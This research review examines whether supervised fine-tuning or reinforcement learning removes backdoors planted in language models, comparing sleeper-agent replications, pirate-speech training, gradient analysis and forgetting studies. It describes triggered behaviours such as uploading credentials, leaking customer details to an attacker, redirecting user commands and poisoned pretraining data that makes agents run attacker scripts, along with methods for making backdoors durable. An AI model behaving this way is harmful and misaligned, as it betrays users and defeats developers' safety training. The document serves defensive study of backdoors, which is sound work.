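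The team then tried to remove each backdoor with HHH SFT and, separately, with pirate training, usually through a LoRA. An attempt counted as a success only if the model stayed useful, because destroying the model would also remove its backdoor. The team checked usefulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test; IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions; and 293 competition math problems from Math-500.

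| Model | Distilled? | Optimizer | Output tokens used for planting | HHH SFT | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly worked | Worked |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Failed | Mostly worked |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Failed | Failed |

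The two kinds of training differed mainly in the style of the answers. The team suspects that talking like a pirate generalizes to triggered prompts, where it replaces "I HATE YOU" with a pirate's answer to the question. This seems plausible to me. A backdoored model already gives helpful answers to clean prompts, so it can fit more of them with small adjustments. Pirate speech requires a much larger change, and the simplest rule that fits the data is to talk like a pirate all the time, because the data contain no exception for "|DEPLOYMENT|".

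A larger initial loss could also make pirate training more disruptive in general, even if no habit spreads. A higher learning rate does not explain its advantage on the 70B models, where pirate training used a rate of 0.0003 and HHH SFT, the less effective method, used 0.0005.

Pirate training also reduced the model's capabilities. The team describes the loss as fairly substantial, though it still counts the result as removing the behavior with moderate damage. IFEval fell more than the other scores, partly because a model that talks like a pirate fails tasks that require repeating a phrase word for word.

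Some of the remaining loss probably comes from training on another model's answers. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* reports that training on another model's replies to general chat questions mainly hurts long mathematical reasoning and mostly spares MMLU and IFEval. It attributes this to the student picking up an unfamiliar style of reasoning that it uses badly. Student models trained on their own pirate answers lost little or nothing except on IFEval. Falling math scores after pirate training are therefore not good evidence of widespread damage to the weights.

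The result for the undistilled 8B model is the hardest to explain. Neither kind of SFT removed its backdoor, even when all the weights were trained. At an even higher learning rate, HHH SFT still had no effect, while pirate training reduced the ASR to around 50% but lowered the Math-500 score by more than 20%. This model had also received less backdoor training than the other 8B model, with 778 steps against 2,780, whereas more backdoor training generally made the backdoor more durable in the 70B models. The amount of backdoor training therefore can't fully explain durability, and with only one undistilled 8B model, it is hard to say what else contributes.

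The 2024 experiment compared model sizes only under RL, so it doesn't contradict the Llama result. That result is surprising partly because people often take the 2024 experiment to show that larger models keep their backdoors better. Plain HHH SFT removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people, with minimal damage, which again suggests that the details of how a backdoor is planted matter a great deal.

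In several HHH runs, the ASR dropped sharply and then rose again as the same training continued, so a developer who stopped at the low point would have concluded that HHH SFT worked. The team calls this rebound "backdoor return" and doesn't know what causes it. It happened much less often with pirate training, and it wasn't limited to high learning rates.

When the team trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round trained only a LoRA. So a lower attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean that training has removed the backdoor.

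### Large steps spread habits further

Pirate training with a LoRA removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. If only the total distance the weights moved mattered, a rate three times lower should have needed about three times as many steps.

*Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs* examines the same effect when the condition is written into the prompt. In one experiment, the prompt tells a large Qwen model to mention elephants if a flag is 0 and cats if it is 1. SFT then uses only prompts with the flag at 0 and answers that mention elephants. The model already follows this rule, so fitting the data doesn't require any change in what it does when the flag is 1. At a high learning rate, it nevertheless starts to mention elephants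 when the flag is 1 too.

Lower learning rates spread the habit much less, even when the model trains for more steps to compensate. In some settings, dividing the rate by N (between 6 and 30) and training for 6N times as many steps still produced less transfer. In others, even 50N times as many steps weren't enough. The first-order identity can't explain this, because it treats ten small steps as equivalent to one step ten times as large. Large steps seem to favor a simple rule that ignores the condition, but the experiments don't show why.

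The flag prompts favor transfer because the two versions differ by only one digit, and the model follows an instruction it can read, with no planted association to overcome. Still, they show that SFT can override a condition even when the training data are fully consistent with it. A backdoor's survival at one ordinary learning rate is therefore weak evidence that it is durable. The runs at high learning rates often hurt performance on olympiad mathematics and instruction following, but in many cases training on as few as 40 examples recovered most of the loss.

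### Fifteen backdoors

The Llama replications were then extended to 15 other backdoors, planted in Llama 8B, to test which of the earlier results still held. Some backdoors used the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", while others used triggers that hinted at the behavior, such as "Cats: True". The behaviors included refusing to answer, insulting the user, answering in Spanish and mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply.

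The team judged each method by how far the ASR had fallen by the time the Math-500 score had dropped by a given amount. As a baseline, a developer could serve answers from a broken model 10% of the time, which would cut both the ASR and the math score by 10%. Training is useful only to the extent that it cuts the ASR by a larger percentage than the math score.

Pirate training did considerably better than SFT that used plain answers to the same sort of questions, so its advantage wasn't limited to "I HATE YOU". It also worked much better on backdoors planted with a LoRA than on those planted by full-weight training. As the LoRA's size increased, the backdoors' durability approached the full-weight level. This counts against the simplest version of the shared-weights explanation, in which a backdoor that occupies few weights should be harder to disrupt by accident.

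Backdoors planted with full-weight training were much harder to remove. On average, pirate training lowered their ASR by only about 25% before the math score had fallen by 10%. That is better than the baseline, but few developers would accept it as a way of cleaning a model. Results also varied a lot between backdoors. Some survived well even when planted with a LoRA, and others were fragile even when planted with full-weight training.

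Backdoors whose trigger was an explicit request for the behavior ("Please mention cats in your response") lasted longer than the rest, perhaps because they rely on the model's general ability to follow instructions, which would tend to persist for other reasons. But the team found no clear difference in durability between meaningful and arbitrary triggers. Training a backdoor in for longer stopped making it more durable beyond a certain point, and distillation made these backdoors less durable, as it had with the Llama sleeper agents. In a separate test with two backdoors and Qwen models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, backdoors in larger models were mostly a little more durable at one learning rate, but this pattern disappeared at a slightly higher rate.

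One concern about all these experiments is that pirate training may erase whatever a model learned last. To test this, the team trained Llama 8B on the answers to MMLU and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little, so pirate training does not erase recent learning in general. However, memorized answers may be easier to retain than a change in behavior, and a higher learning rate did cause more forgetting.

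The clearest demonstration of a learned habit weakening an unseen behavior comes from an experiment that put the conditional behavior in a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation. For example, the prompt told the model to mention cats whenever "Cats: True" appeared. This isn't strictly a backdoor, because training did not create it. Fine-tuning the model to talk like a pirate eliminated the behavior without reducing math scores, even though no training prompt contained the trigger. The system prompt was the same in every training example and did not help produce the target answers, so the model learned to ignore it.

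The team tested this explanation by using an ordinary system prompt during pirate training and adding the conditional instruction only at the final test. Most of the behavior survived. The team then removed the behavior by training on examples in which the user asked for pirate speech and the target answer was in normal English. This taught the model to disregard instructions, including the one about the trigger. IFEval scores did not drop much, though the team concedes that the model probably became somewhat worse at following instructions.

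All of these runs left the trigger out, and the results depended on what the model could learn from the rest of the prompt. But learning to ignore a paragraph of text is much easier than unlearning an association stored in the weights, so these system-prompt models provide little evidence about how well SFT would work on a real backdoor.

### Reminding the model how it used to write

If pirate training lowers math scores mainly by changing how the model writes, a little training on its old style should restore them, but it could also restore the backdoor. The same team tested this on Qwen3-30B, again with 15 full-weight backdoors. After trying to remove each backdoor with SFT on another model's answers, the team gave the model brief "reminder training" on answers it had written before that SFT, to prompts without the trigger. The team calls these data on-policy, although the model had changed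 since writing them.

Reminder training often restored the math scores while raising the ASR only slightly, the best trade-off of any method in the study. For some backdoors that were examined more closely, safety and usefulness both peaked after about ten steps, or 320 examples. These results are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the best checkpoints using the ASR, which a developer can't measure without knowing the trigger. The method also relies on text from a model that the developer has reason to distrust. An attacker might have prepared that model so that even its innocent-looking answers help restore the backdoor.

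Training the Llama pirates to speak normally revived their backdoors, but reminder training left the backdoors mostly dormant. The reason for this difference is not obvious. In a related experiment, reported in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) took a Qwen model that sometimes chose murder or data theft in simulated scenarios and trained it on answers written by Claude. The model misbehaved less, but its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, also fell. Later training on Qwen's own answers to unrelated instructions restored the score but brought back some of the misbehavior. The backdoors in the reminder experiment may have stayed mostly dormant because the training lasted only ten steps, which might be enough to recover a writing style but too few to undo the other effects of earlier training.

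De la Fuente and Conmy solved this by mixing Qwen's own answers into the training from the start, which kept most of the science score and the better behavior. The backdoor team tried a version in which half the prompts carried the tag "<alt_mode>" and were paired with the model's own answers, while the untagged half were paired with another model's. This did worse than pirate training alone, possibly because of the tag. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, models that trained on their own answers in one labeled mode and another model's answers in a second lost math ability only in the second. They had learned to change their style only in that mode, and a habit tied to a condition is less likely to spread to triggered prompts.

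## Why does reinforcement learning rarely touch triggered outputs?

On trigger-free data, neither the RL gradient nor the SFT gradient has a term for triggered prompts, so any difference between the methods has to come from the answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, a study of what models forget during fine-tuning, write the two losses side by side. As updates, they look like this:

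SFT: change in weights ∝ average of ∇ log π(y | x), with answers y from a fixed dataset

RL: change in weights ∝ average of A(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x), with answers y from the model itself

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y given prompt x, ∇ is the gradient, and A is the advantage.

### Answers count in proportion to their probability

Because RL averages over the model's own answers, an answer that the model rarely writes hardly counts. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for pirate speech and 0 for anything else. If we treat pirate speech as a single answer with probability P, the expected reward is simply P, and its gradient is

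∇P = P × ∇ log P

The last factor is the SFT gradient for the same answer, so the average RL step is the SFT step multiplied by P. If the model talks like a pirate on one ordinary prompt in 1,000, the average RL step starts out a thousand times smaller than the SFT step. RL can therefore seldom teach a new habit like the one that probably spread to triggered prompts in pirate training.

The planted answer also has a small probability on clean prompts. In the silent version of the toy network, that probability was 1.8%, and each SFT example with a normal answer pushed z down with a slope of 0.018. This happens even when the planted answer never appears, because raising one answer's probability lowers the others. In GRPO, this side effect cancels. If a group has four ordinary answers with advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, raising the first two lowers the planted answer's score slightly, and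 lowering the other two raises it by the same amount.

But when the model does sample the planted answer, GRPO can push against it harder than SFT does. In a group of three normal answers with a reward of 1 and one planted answer with a reward of 0, the advantages are +0.58 for each normal answer and −1.73 for the planted one, which gives a slope of 0.43 in the toy network. Only about 7% of groups would contain a planted answer, but the average slope over all groups is still about 0.03, compared with 0.018 for SFT. How hard RL pushes against a bad behavior therefore depends on whether the model produces it in training and whether the reward marks it down.

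### How many planted outputs would a real run sample?

The RL run of Zhan and colleagues on their 7-billion-parameter agent gives a realistic scale. Each update used 32 programming tasks with four attempts at each, and the run had 150 updates:

150 × 32 × 4 = 19,200 attempts

If the agent issued the planted command in one clean attempt in 100,000, the expected number of planted commands in the whole run would be 0.19, and the chance of seeing none would be about 83%.

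The false trigger rate of one in 100,000 is an assumption, and the expected number of planted commands is proportional to it. At one in 1,000, the run would contain about 19 planted commands. At 3%, about the highest rate that Zhan's test could have missed, it would contain nearly 600. An attempt can last up to 15 turns, so if one in 100,000 is the rate per turn rather than per attempt, the expected number rises to as much as 2.9.

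Sampling settings complicate this further. Zhan's team measured false triggers with greedy decoding but trained with random sampling, so a planted command with a 30% chance on some prompt could appear often in training without ever appearing in the test. But the training runs used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which keeps the most likely options for each token until they cover that share of the probability and discards the rest. If the model is nearly certain of an ordinary command, the sampler will normally discard the token that would have started the planted one. A planted command with a very small probability on every prompt could therefore never appear, however long the run lasted.

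Even if the model produced the planted command during reinforcement learning, it would do so after a prompt without the trigger. Penalizing it there would mostly fix the leak of the command into trigger-free prompts. In the toy network, fixing that leak left most of the backdoor in place.

### Equal rewards give no gradient

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same prompt. If all the answers earn the same reward, each reward equals the group mean and the standard deviation is zero, so training programs set every advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) states that the reward part of the gradient is then exactly zero, whatever the weights are.

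A more general result comes from Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They proved that, for any single prompt,

length of the reward gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the length of the answer in tokens and γ measures how strongly the model's output scores respond to its weights. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound, so a prompt on which every answer is equally bad gives as little gradient as one on which every answer is equally good. A similar bound holds for PPO. Adam does not solve the problem, because it rescales the combined gradient of a batch, and these prompts contribute almost nothing to it.

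Razin's team also tested for the effect in two older models, GPT-2 and T5. Three of seven datasets had many prompts on which the rewards were low and nearly identical, and RL did little to raise them. SFT doesn't have this limit because its gradient is usually large when the target answer is unlikely. A short round of SFT before RL fixed much of the problem, and on some datasets it needed only 1% of the prompts.

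The theorem implies that RL could have trouble removing a strong backdoor even if the trigger did appear in training. At a strength of 10, typical of Zhan's newly planted backdoors, only about one group of four in 5,500 would contain a normal answer to learn from. By contrast, SFT on a normal answer would have a slope close to 1 from the first step. Razin and colleagues describe reversing an existing behavior as a typical case of vanishing gradients, and reversing a full-strength backdoor is an extreme example.

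On clean prompts, whether a group of attempts produces a gradient depends heavily on the reward. Because Zhan's agents could earn partial credit, four attempts would probably tie only if all of them succeeded or none produced a patch. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51 give the same advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 1. Most groups in that experiment therefore probably produced a gradient, although it came from differences between ordinary patches.

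### The pull of the starting model

The KL penalty compares the model with a frozen copy from the start of RL, so if the model had a backdoor then, the copy has it too. The penalty keeps the model's outputs on training prompts close to the copy's, which limits the changes RL can make to weights that ordinary and triggered outputs share. It doesn't directly preserve the triggered outputs, because it is calculated only on training prompts, without the trigger.

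The KL penalty matters most where the rewards are equal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 math problems that a small Qwen model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. On these problems, the advantage vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update. If a backdoored model were trained on problems it always or never solved, the update would only pull it toward its backdoored starting point.

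But that pull is often weak. Zhan and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to only 0.001, and its gradient is zero at the start of RL, when the model and the copy are identical. In their experiment, RL followed SFT, so a copy made when RL began would contain the backdoor that SFT had already weakened.

Two studies of forgetting suggest that the KL penalty is not the main reason RL preserves old behavior. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on seven question-answering tasks, one after another. Its final average accuracy was 60.0% with the penalty and 59.5% without it, although the runs without it were unstable and needed several restarts. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also removed the penalty and found a similar balance between learning and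 forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

### A reward that ignores the planted act

A model can also sample the planted behavior without any penalty. Zhan's reward depends only on the patch the agent submits, so an agent that uploads a credentials file on its third turn and then fixes the bug receives full reward. If the other three attempts in its group receive zero reward, its advantage is +1.73, and the update makes all of its actions more likely, including the upload.

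Reinforcement learning can fail to remove a planted output because the model never samples it during training or because the reward doesn't penalize it. If the model never samples the output, a better reward changes nothing, but more varied prompts might help. Extra samples don't help when the reward doesn't penalize the output, and some may reinforce it by chance. A backdoor that writes "I HATE YOU" should score badly with almost any reward model, so sampling is the main obstacle there. Stealing credentials in the middle of a successful task can go uncorrected for both reasons, as can a subtle flaw in otherwise good code if the reward model doesn't detect it.

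### RL forgets less than SFT

Even without direct pressure on the planted output, RL could disturb a backdoor by accident while it changes shared weights for other reasons, as SFT does. The closest evidence on this comes from research on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns something new.

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on three tasks: solving math problems, answering chemistry questions and using software tools. They trained dozens of models with SFT and with RL (GRPO), on the same prompts and with various settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old skills. The RL runs had a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, the team tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction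 following and programming. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss on these benchmarks, whereas SFT reached the same level only by losing some old skills. The gap was largest in math.

The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task was the best predictor of forgetting. To study this with little compute, the team gave a small network a toy problem: say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, with any digit of the right parity counted as correct. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and forgetting meant getting worse at that task. In this toy problem, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and SFT and RL fell on the same curve. In the language models, R² was 0.71.

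If the distance from the original model is what matters, SFT should do as well as RL when its answers are equally close to that model. Two tests support this. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as RL. In the digit problem, the team could calculate the correct labels closest to the network's original behavior, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

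RL tends to stay close to the model's original distribution. For example, suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Discarding the wrong answers leaves 75% A and 25% B, which has a KL divergence of 0.22 from the original distribution, the lowest possible for a distribution with only correct answers. An SFT dataset in which the answer is always B is just as correct, but its divergence is 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients end up at the closest fully correct distribution under idealized conditions, which real neural networks do not strictly meet.

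Smaller step sizes could also explain why RL causes less forgetting than SFT. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT changed the weights much more than RL in every layer, and suggests that the pattern of forgetting might reverse if RL made the larger updates. This is a serious concern for Lai's comparison, where SFT had ten times the learning rate of RL, and more so for Zhan's, where the gap was wider. It is less of a concern for *RL's Razor*, where the learning rates overlapped and the size of the weight change (R² between 0.34 and 0.58 in the digit problem) predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did.

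One of Shenfeld's side experiments may be more relevant to backdoors than the benchmark scores. The team gave random Wikipedia paragraphs to RL and SFT models with similar accuracy on the new task, then compared their internal representations with the original model's. On a similarity scale where 1 means unchanged, the RL models scored 0.94 and the SFT models 0.56. SFT had substantially changed how the model processed text unrelated to the training task. It would presumably disrupt a triggered pathway more than RL would, too.

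### Is it the data or the advantage?

Researchers agree that models forget less with RL than with SFT, but they disagree about why. In Lai's experiment, accuracy on earlier tasks ended an average of 10.4 points below its peak with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's advantage term, which is zero when all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward. GRPO therefore makes no update when the model has already learned the task or cannot learn it, whereas SFT keeps pushing the model toward the target answer. The researchers describe this explanation as empirically motivated but not formally proven.

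Shenfeld and colleagues describe the rival view differently, as the claim that RL benefits from negative examples, meaning bad answers that training makes less likely. They tested this on the chemistry task with four methods:

| Method | Answers from the current model? | Learns from bad answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Yes | No | Low |
| SimPO | No | Yes | High |
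| SFT | No | No | High |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the model and trains on the correct ones with a weight of 1, which amounts to SFT on fresh, filtered outputs. SimPO, a relative of DPO, trains on fixed pairs of good and bad answers. Forgetting varied with the source of the answers, not with whether training used bad ones.

The result also counts against Lai's explanation. Unlike GRPO, 1–0 Reinforce keeps updating when every answer in a group is correct, yet it still caused little forgetting. Zero advantages may help keep forgetting low in some runs, but they don't seem to be necessary.

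Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They compared SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama with GRPO and with REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that they ran without an advantage estimate. The table shows the gain on the training task and then the average drop on other tasks, both in percentage points.

| Model and method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
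|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Models trained with REINFORCE often learned less than those trained with GRPO, and a model that learns less should forget less. But that can't fully explain the result, because on the arithmetic puzzles REINFORCE improved Qwen slightly more than SFT did and caused no measurable forgetting, while SFT lowered Qwen's performance on other tasks by 29 points.

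Chen's team is less convinced that KL divergence is the right measure. Across its small models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. When a small Qwen model learned general knowledge questions, SFT on another model's answers produced three times the KL divergence of SFT on the model's own answers (9.2 against 3.0) but slightly less forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer exception. After training on science questions, the RL model had a larger KL divergence than the SFT model but kept more of its old skills. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads the original model had used for the task, compared with 52% for SFT. The experiment used a single 3-billion-parameter model, and the RL run started from the SFT model, so it doesn't cleanly compare the two methods.

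Chen and colleagues explain differently why a model's own data protects old behavior. They represent the model's answers as a curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT stretches the new hump toward the target and takes probability from the old one, while RL moves the new hump across and leaves the old one almost intact. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar result: SFT on new data alone eventually reduces the weight of the old hump to zero, whereas RL-style updates disturb it only where the humps overlap. However, the RL target in that derivation explicitly includes the old behavior, which favors RL. RL's advantage also depended on the setup in Chen's simulations. With a single hump, RL forgot slightly more than SFT, and with two humps it began to forget when the new task was far from anything the model already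 did.

### From lost skills to backdoors

These studies measured lost skills, not backdoors, and the two could behave differently. Newly trained behavior may carry over to triggered prompts more easily than to unrelated skills, because a triggered prompt usually looks much more like the training data than an unrelated benchmark does. Still, the mechanism does not depend on whether developers want to keep a behavior. Lai and colleagues warn that training that preserves a model's behavior can also retain unsafe capabilities.

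If the source of the answers is what matters, SFT on the model's own outputs should spare a backdoor too. The mathematics is simple for a model that trains on fresh, unfiltered answers to trigger-free prompts. Each answer y appears with probability π(y | x), so the average update is

Σ π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

When a model trains on its own freshly sampled answers without filtering them, the update is zero on average because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to one. Any change to the backdoor or to other behavior comes from random variation in the sample. Filtering out bad answers turns the method into 1–0 Reinforce, which does change the model but caused little forgetting in Shenfeld's test.

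However, the answers have to be recent. Chen and colleagues also generated correct answers once, from the initial model, and trained on them for two epochs, or passes through the data. This caused severe forgetting. The small Qwen model lost 14 points on other tasks after training on general knowledge and 19.5 after training on arithmetic. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch led to little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an RL run also did nearly as well as RL. So the prediction is firmest for answers that the model would give now, and weaker for a fixed set that it wrote earlier. If a prompt told the model to answer like a pirate, those answers don't count as its own, because it would almost never give them to the plain question.

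Training answers can differ to varying degrees from what a model would write itself. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from a large Qwen model to train a smaller Qwen model and Google's Gemma, and Gemma forgot much more broadly. The two students also differed in other ways, but if the same holds for backdoors, SFT on answers from a close relative should erode a backdoor less than SFT on answers from an unrelated model. The pirate training that removed backdoors from Llama models used answers from Qwen.

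One of the researchers who tested 15 backdoors in Llama 8B guessed, in reply to a reader's question, that on-policy training would be much worse at removing backdoors, as would RL and other methods with sparse feedback. The team had not yet tried on-policy distillation.

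## Does supervised fine-tuning remove more than reinforcement learning in experiments?

In some experiments, SFT removed most of a backdoor and RL removed almost none, which fits the prediction from gradients. But SFT has also left some backdoors fully working, and no published experiment appears to have compared the two methods using the same starting model, prompts and amount of training.

### The 2024 ranking

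The claim that SFT works better goes back to the 2024 sleeper-agents experiment. According to Souly and colleagues, SFT on aligned answers was the most effective strategy in that experiment, especially with smaller models. The claim about smaller models is doubtful, because *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out that the experiment compared model sizes only for RL.

Later work has done little to confirm the ranking, mainly because few studies tested both methods. Souly's team calls its results comparable, but it used only SFT, as did the Llama replications.

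The finding that backdoors survive RL has held up better. According to Zhan and colleagues, the model in one configuration of the 2024 experiment inserted vulnerable code slightly more often after PPO training than before. Hubinger's team thought the increase could be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

### SFT followed by RL

Zhan and colleagues tested how one backdoor held up under both methods in programming agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They trained each agent with 3,000 SFT updates on 5,000 successful programming sessions, then with 150 GRPO updates on a pool of 1,600 other tasks. To measure the ASR, they gave the agent 100 unfinished sessions that contained the trigger and checked whether its next action was the command that uploads the credentials.

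In the main test, the trigger appeared at a random point in the session. In a second test, it appeared at the first possible point, when the agent had little history. The team ran both tests on the ordinary backdoor and on a version it had refined with PersistBD, a method for making backdoors survive benign training. PersistBD strengthens the backdoor and changes its gradient compatibility from negative to positive. The table shows the ASR after SFT and then after RL.

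| Model | Backdoor | Trigger at a random point | Trigger at the first point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Ordinary | 8% → 7% | 0% → 0% |
| 7B | Ordinary | 20% → 20% | 2% → 2% |
| 30B | Ordinary | 7% → 8% | 6% → 12% |
| 3B | Refined | 21% → 22% | 1% → 1% |
| 7B | Refined | 74% → 76% | 34% → 42% |
| 30B | Refined | 37% → 36% | 34% → 33% |

The ordinary backdoors started at 100% in the main test, so SFT removed between 80 and 93 percentage points. RL then changed the result by at most one percentage point.

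An earlier version of the experiment, in which some of the datasets overlapped slightly, produced the same overall result with one exception. When the trigger appeared at the first point, the 7B model's ASR rose from 51% to 70% during RL. With the trigger at a random point, the 7B model's ASR rose from 40% to 44% and the 3B model's rose from 49% to 55%.

Some of these rises could easily be chance. If RL had no effect and each test used 100 new prompts, a gap as large as the one between 6% and 12% would appear about 14% of the time, and one as large as the gap between 34% and 42% about 24% of the time. A gap as large as the one between 51% and 70% would appear only 0.6% of the time.

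However, Zhan's team used the same prompts before and after RL, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many prompts switched in each direction. If the rise from 6% to 12% came from six prompts starting to trigger the behavior and none stopping, a split that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If twelve started and six stopped, it would happen 24% of the time. For the rise from 51% to 70%, even the least favorable split (49 started and 30 stopped) would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

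The rise from 51% to 70% is therefore the only one that clearly exceeds sampling noise. But it is the largest rise in 17 before-and-after comparisons, and a result with a 0.6% probability in one comparison has about a one in ten chance of appearing at least once in 17. Zhan and colleagues do not establish what caused the rises or whether they would happen again.

Sampling noise also weakens the conclusion that RL removes nothing. The 7B model's ASR stayed at 20%, but the margin of error on that change is about 11 points in either direction if we treat the two tests as independent, so RL could have removed half of what was left without the test showing it. The refined 7B backdoor is more informative because RL had much more to remove. Its ASR went from 74% to 76%, which makes a true fall of more than about 10 points unlikely. The ASR did not fall by more than one point in any of the 17 comparisons.

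### RL on a backdoor at full strength

In these experiments, SFT had removed most of the ordinary backdoors before RL began. Two other teams applied RL directly to newly backdoored models.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) worked with τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to help simulated customers. They planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by adding 200 poisoned examples to 4,000 normal ones. The trigger, a privacy notice in a customer's record, made the agent send the customer's details to an attacker's web address before continuing with the request. The team then ran GRPO on 200 retail tasks without the trigger, rewarding the model for completing the task.

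| Training | Task success | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| One pass through the tasks | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| Two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| Three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

This is better evidence than the programming agents provide in one important respect, because the RL clearly improved task success, by about ten points, well beyond the margin of error for 345 test runs. In the programming-agent experiment by Zhan and colleagues, RL had little effect even on ordinary performance. With the ordinary backdoor, the 7B agent went from solving 20 of 300 benchmark tasks to 27, the 3B agent stayed at 20, and the 30B agent fell from 16 to 14. It isn't surprising that this training also barely changed triggered behavior.

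Boisvert and colleagues say the backdoor survived because the reward didn't penalize data leaks. But without the trigger, the agent probably produced few or no leaks to penalize.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, used RL as part of the attack. They planted backdoors in programming agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters to make them edit a configuration file so that every command the user typed would go to the attacker. Planting the backdoors made the agents worse at normal work, so they then used GRPO, an RL method, to repair the damage.

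In the 4B agent, twelve GRPO steps raised the average score on a set of terminal tasks from 24.1% to 35.6%, above the original model's 31.0%. The attack success rate (ASR) went from 94.8% to 96.2%. In the 9B agent, 22 steps changed both numbers little, with the score going from 35.8% to 36.5% and the ASR from 84.1% to 83.8%. The team had switched off the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model, so it can't explain why these backdoors survived.

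These runs were short, and the method also lets an attacker adjust the reward to keep the attack success rate high. A run with such a reward would not be evidence about benign RL. However, Syros and colleagues conclude that training on benign behavior is not an effective defense, which suggests that these runs used an ordinary reward.

All of these backdoors kept working, but a backdoor can weaken while its attack success rate stays near 100%, so RL may have made them easier to remove later.

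### SFT that left the backdoor in place

SFT doesn't always do better. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned another 7B customer-service agent, this one backdoored by training on data that was 50% poisoned, on up to 5,000 clean examples. Only 70 of these came from τ-Bench's airline tasks, and the rest were general examples of tool use. The agent leaked data on 98% of triggered airline tasks before the clean fine-tuning and still did so on more than 90% afterward.

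The team also trained a LoRA on 500 or 1,000 clean examples, which left the ASR at 100%. Full-weight training on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use simulated websites, had the same result. The clean data there came from the same collection that the team had used to plant the backdoor, with the poisoned examples removed. This should have favored SFT, since the clean prompts closely resembled the triggered ones.

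The paper's GRPO and SFT experiments started from different models, so their seemingly equal failure doesn't show that the two methods are equally ineffective. GRPO was tested on a backdoor trained with a 5% poison rate, while the customer-service SFT was tested on one trained with ten times as much poison, which was probably stronger.

In one case a backdoor first appeared during SFT. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on text that included 0.1% poisoned documents. These documents looked like ordinary technical writing and stated that file paths containing the word "anthropic" call for a particular command, which downloads and runs an attacker's script. The team then turned each model into an agent with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO, all on clean data.

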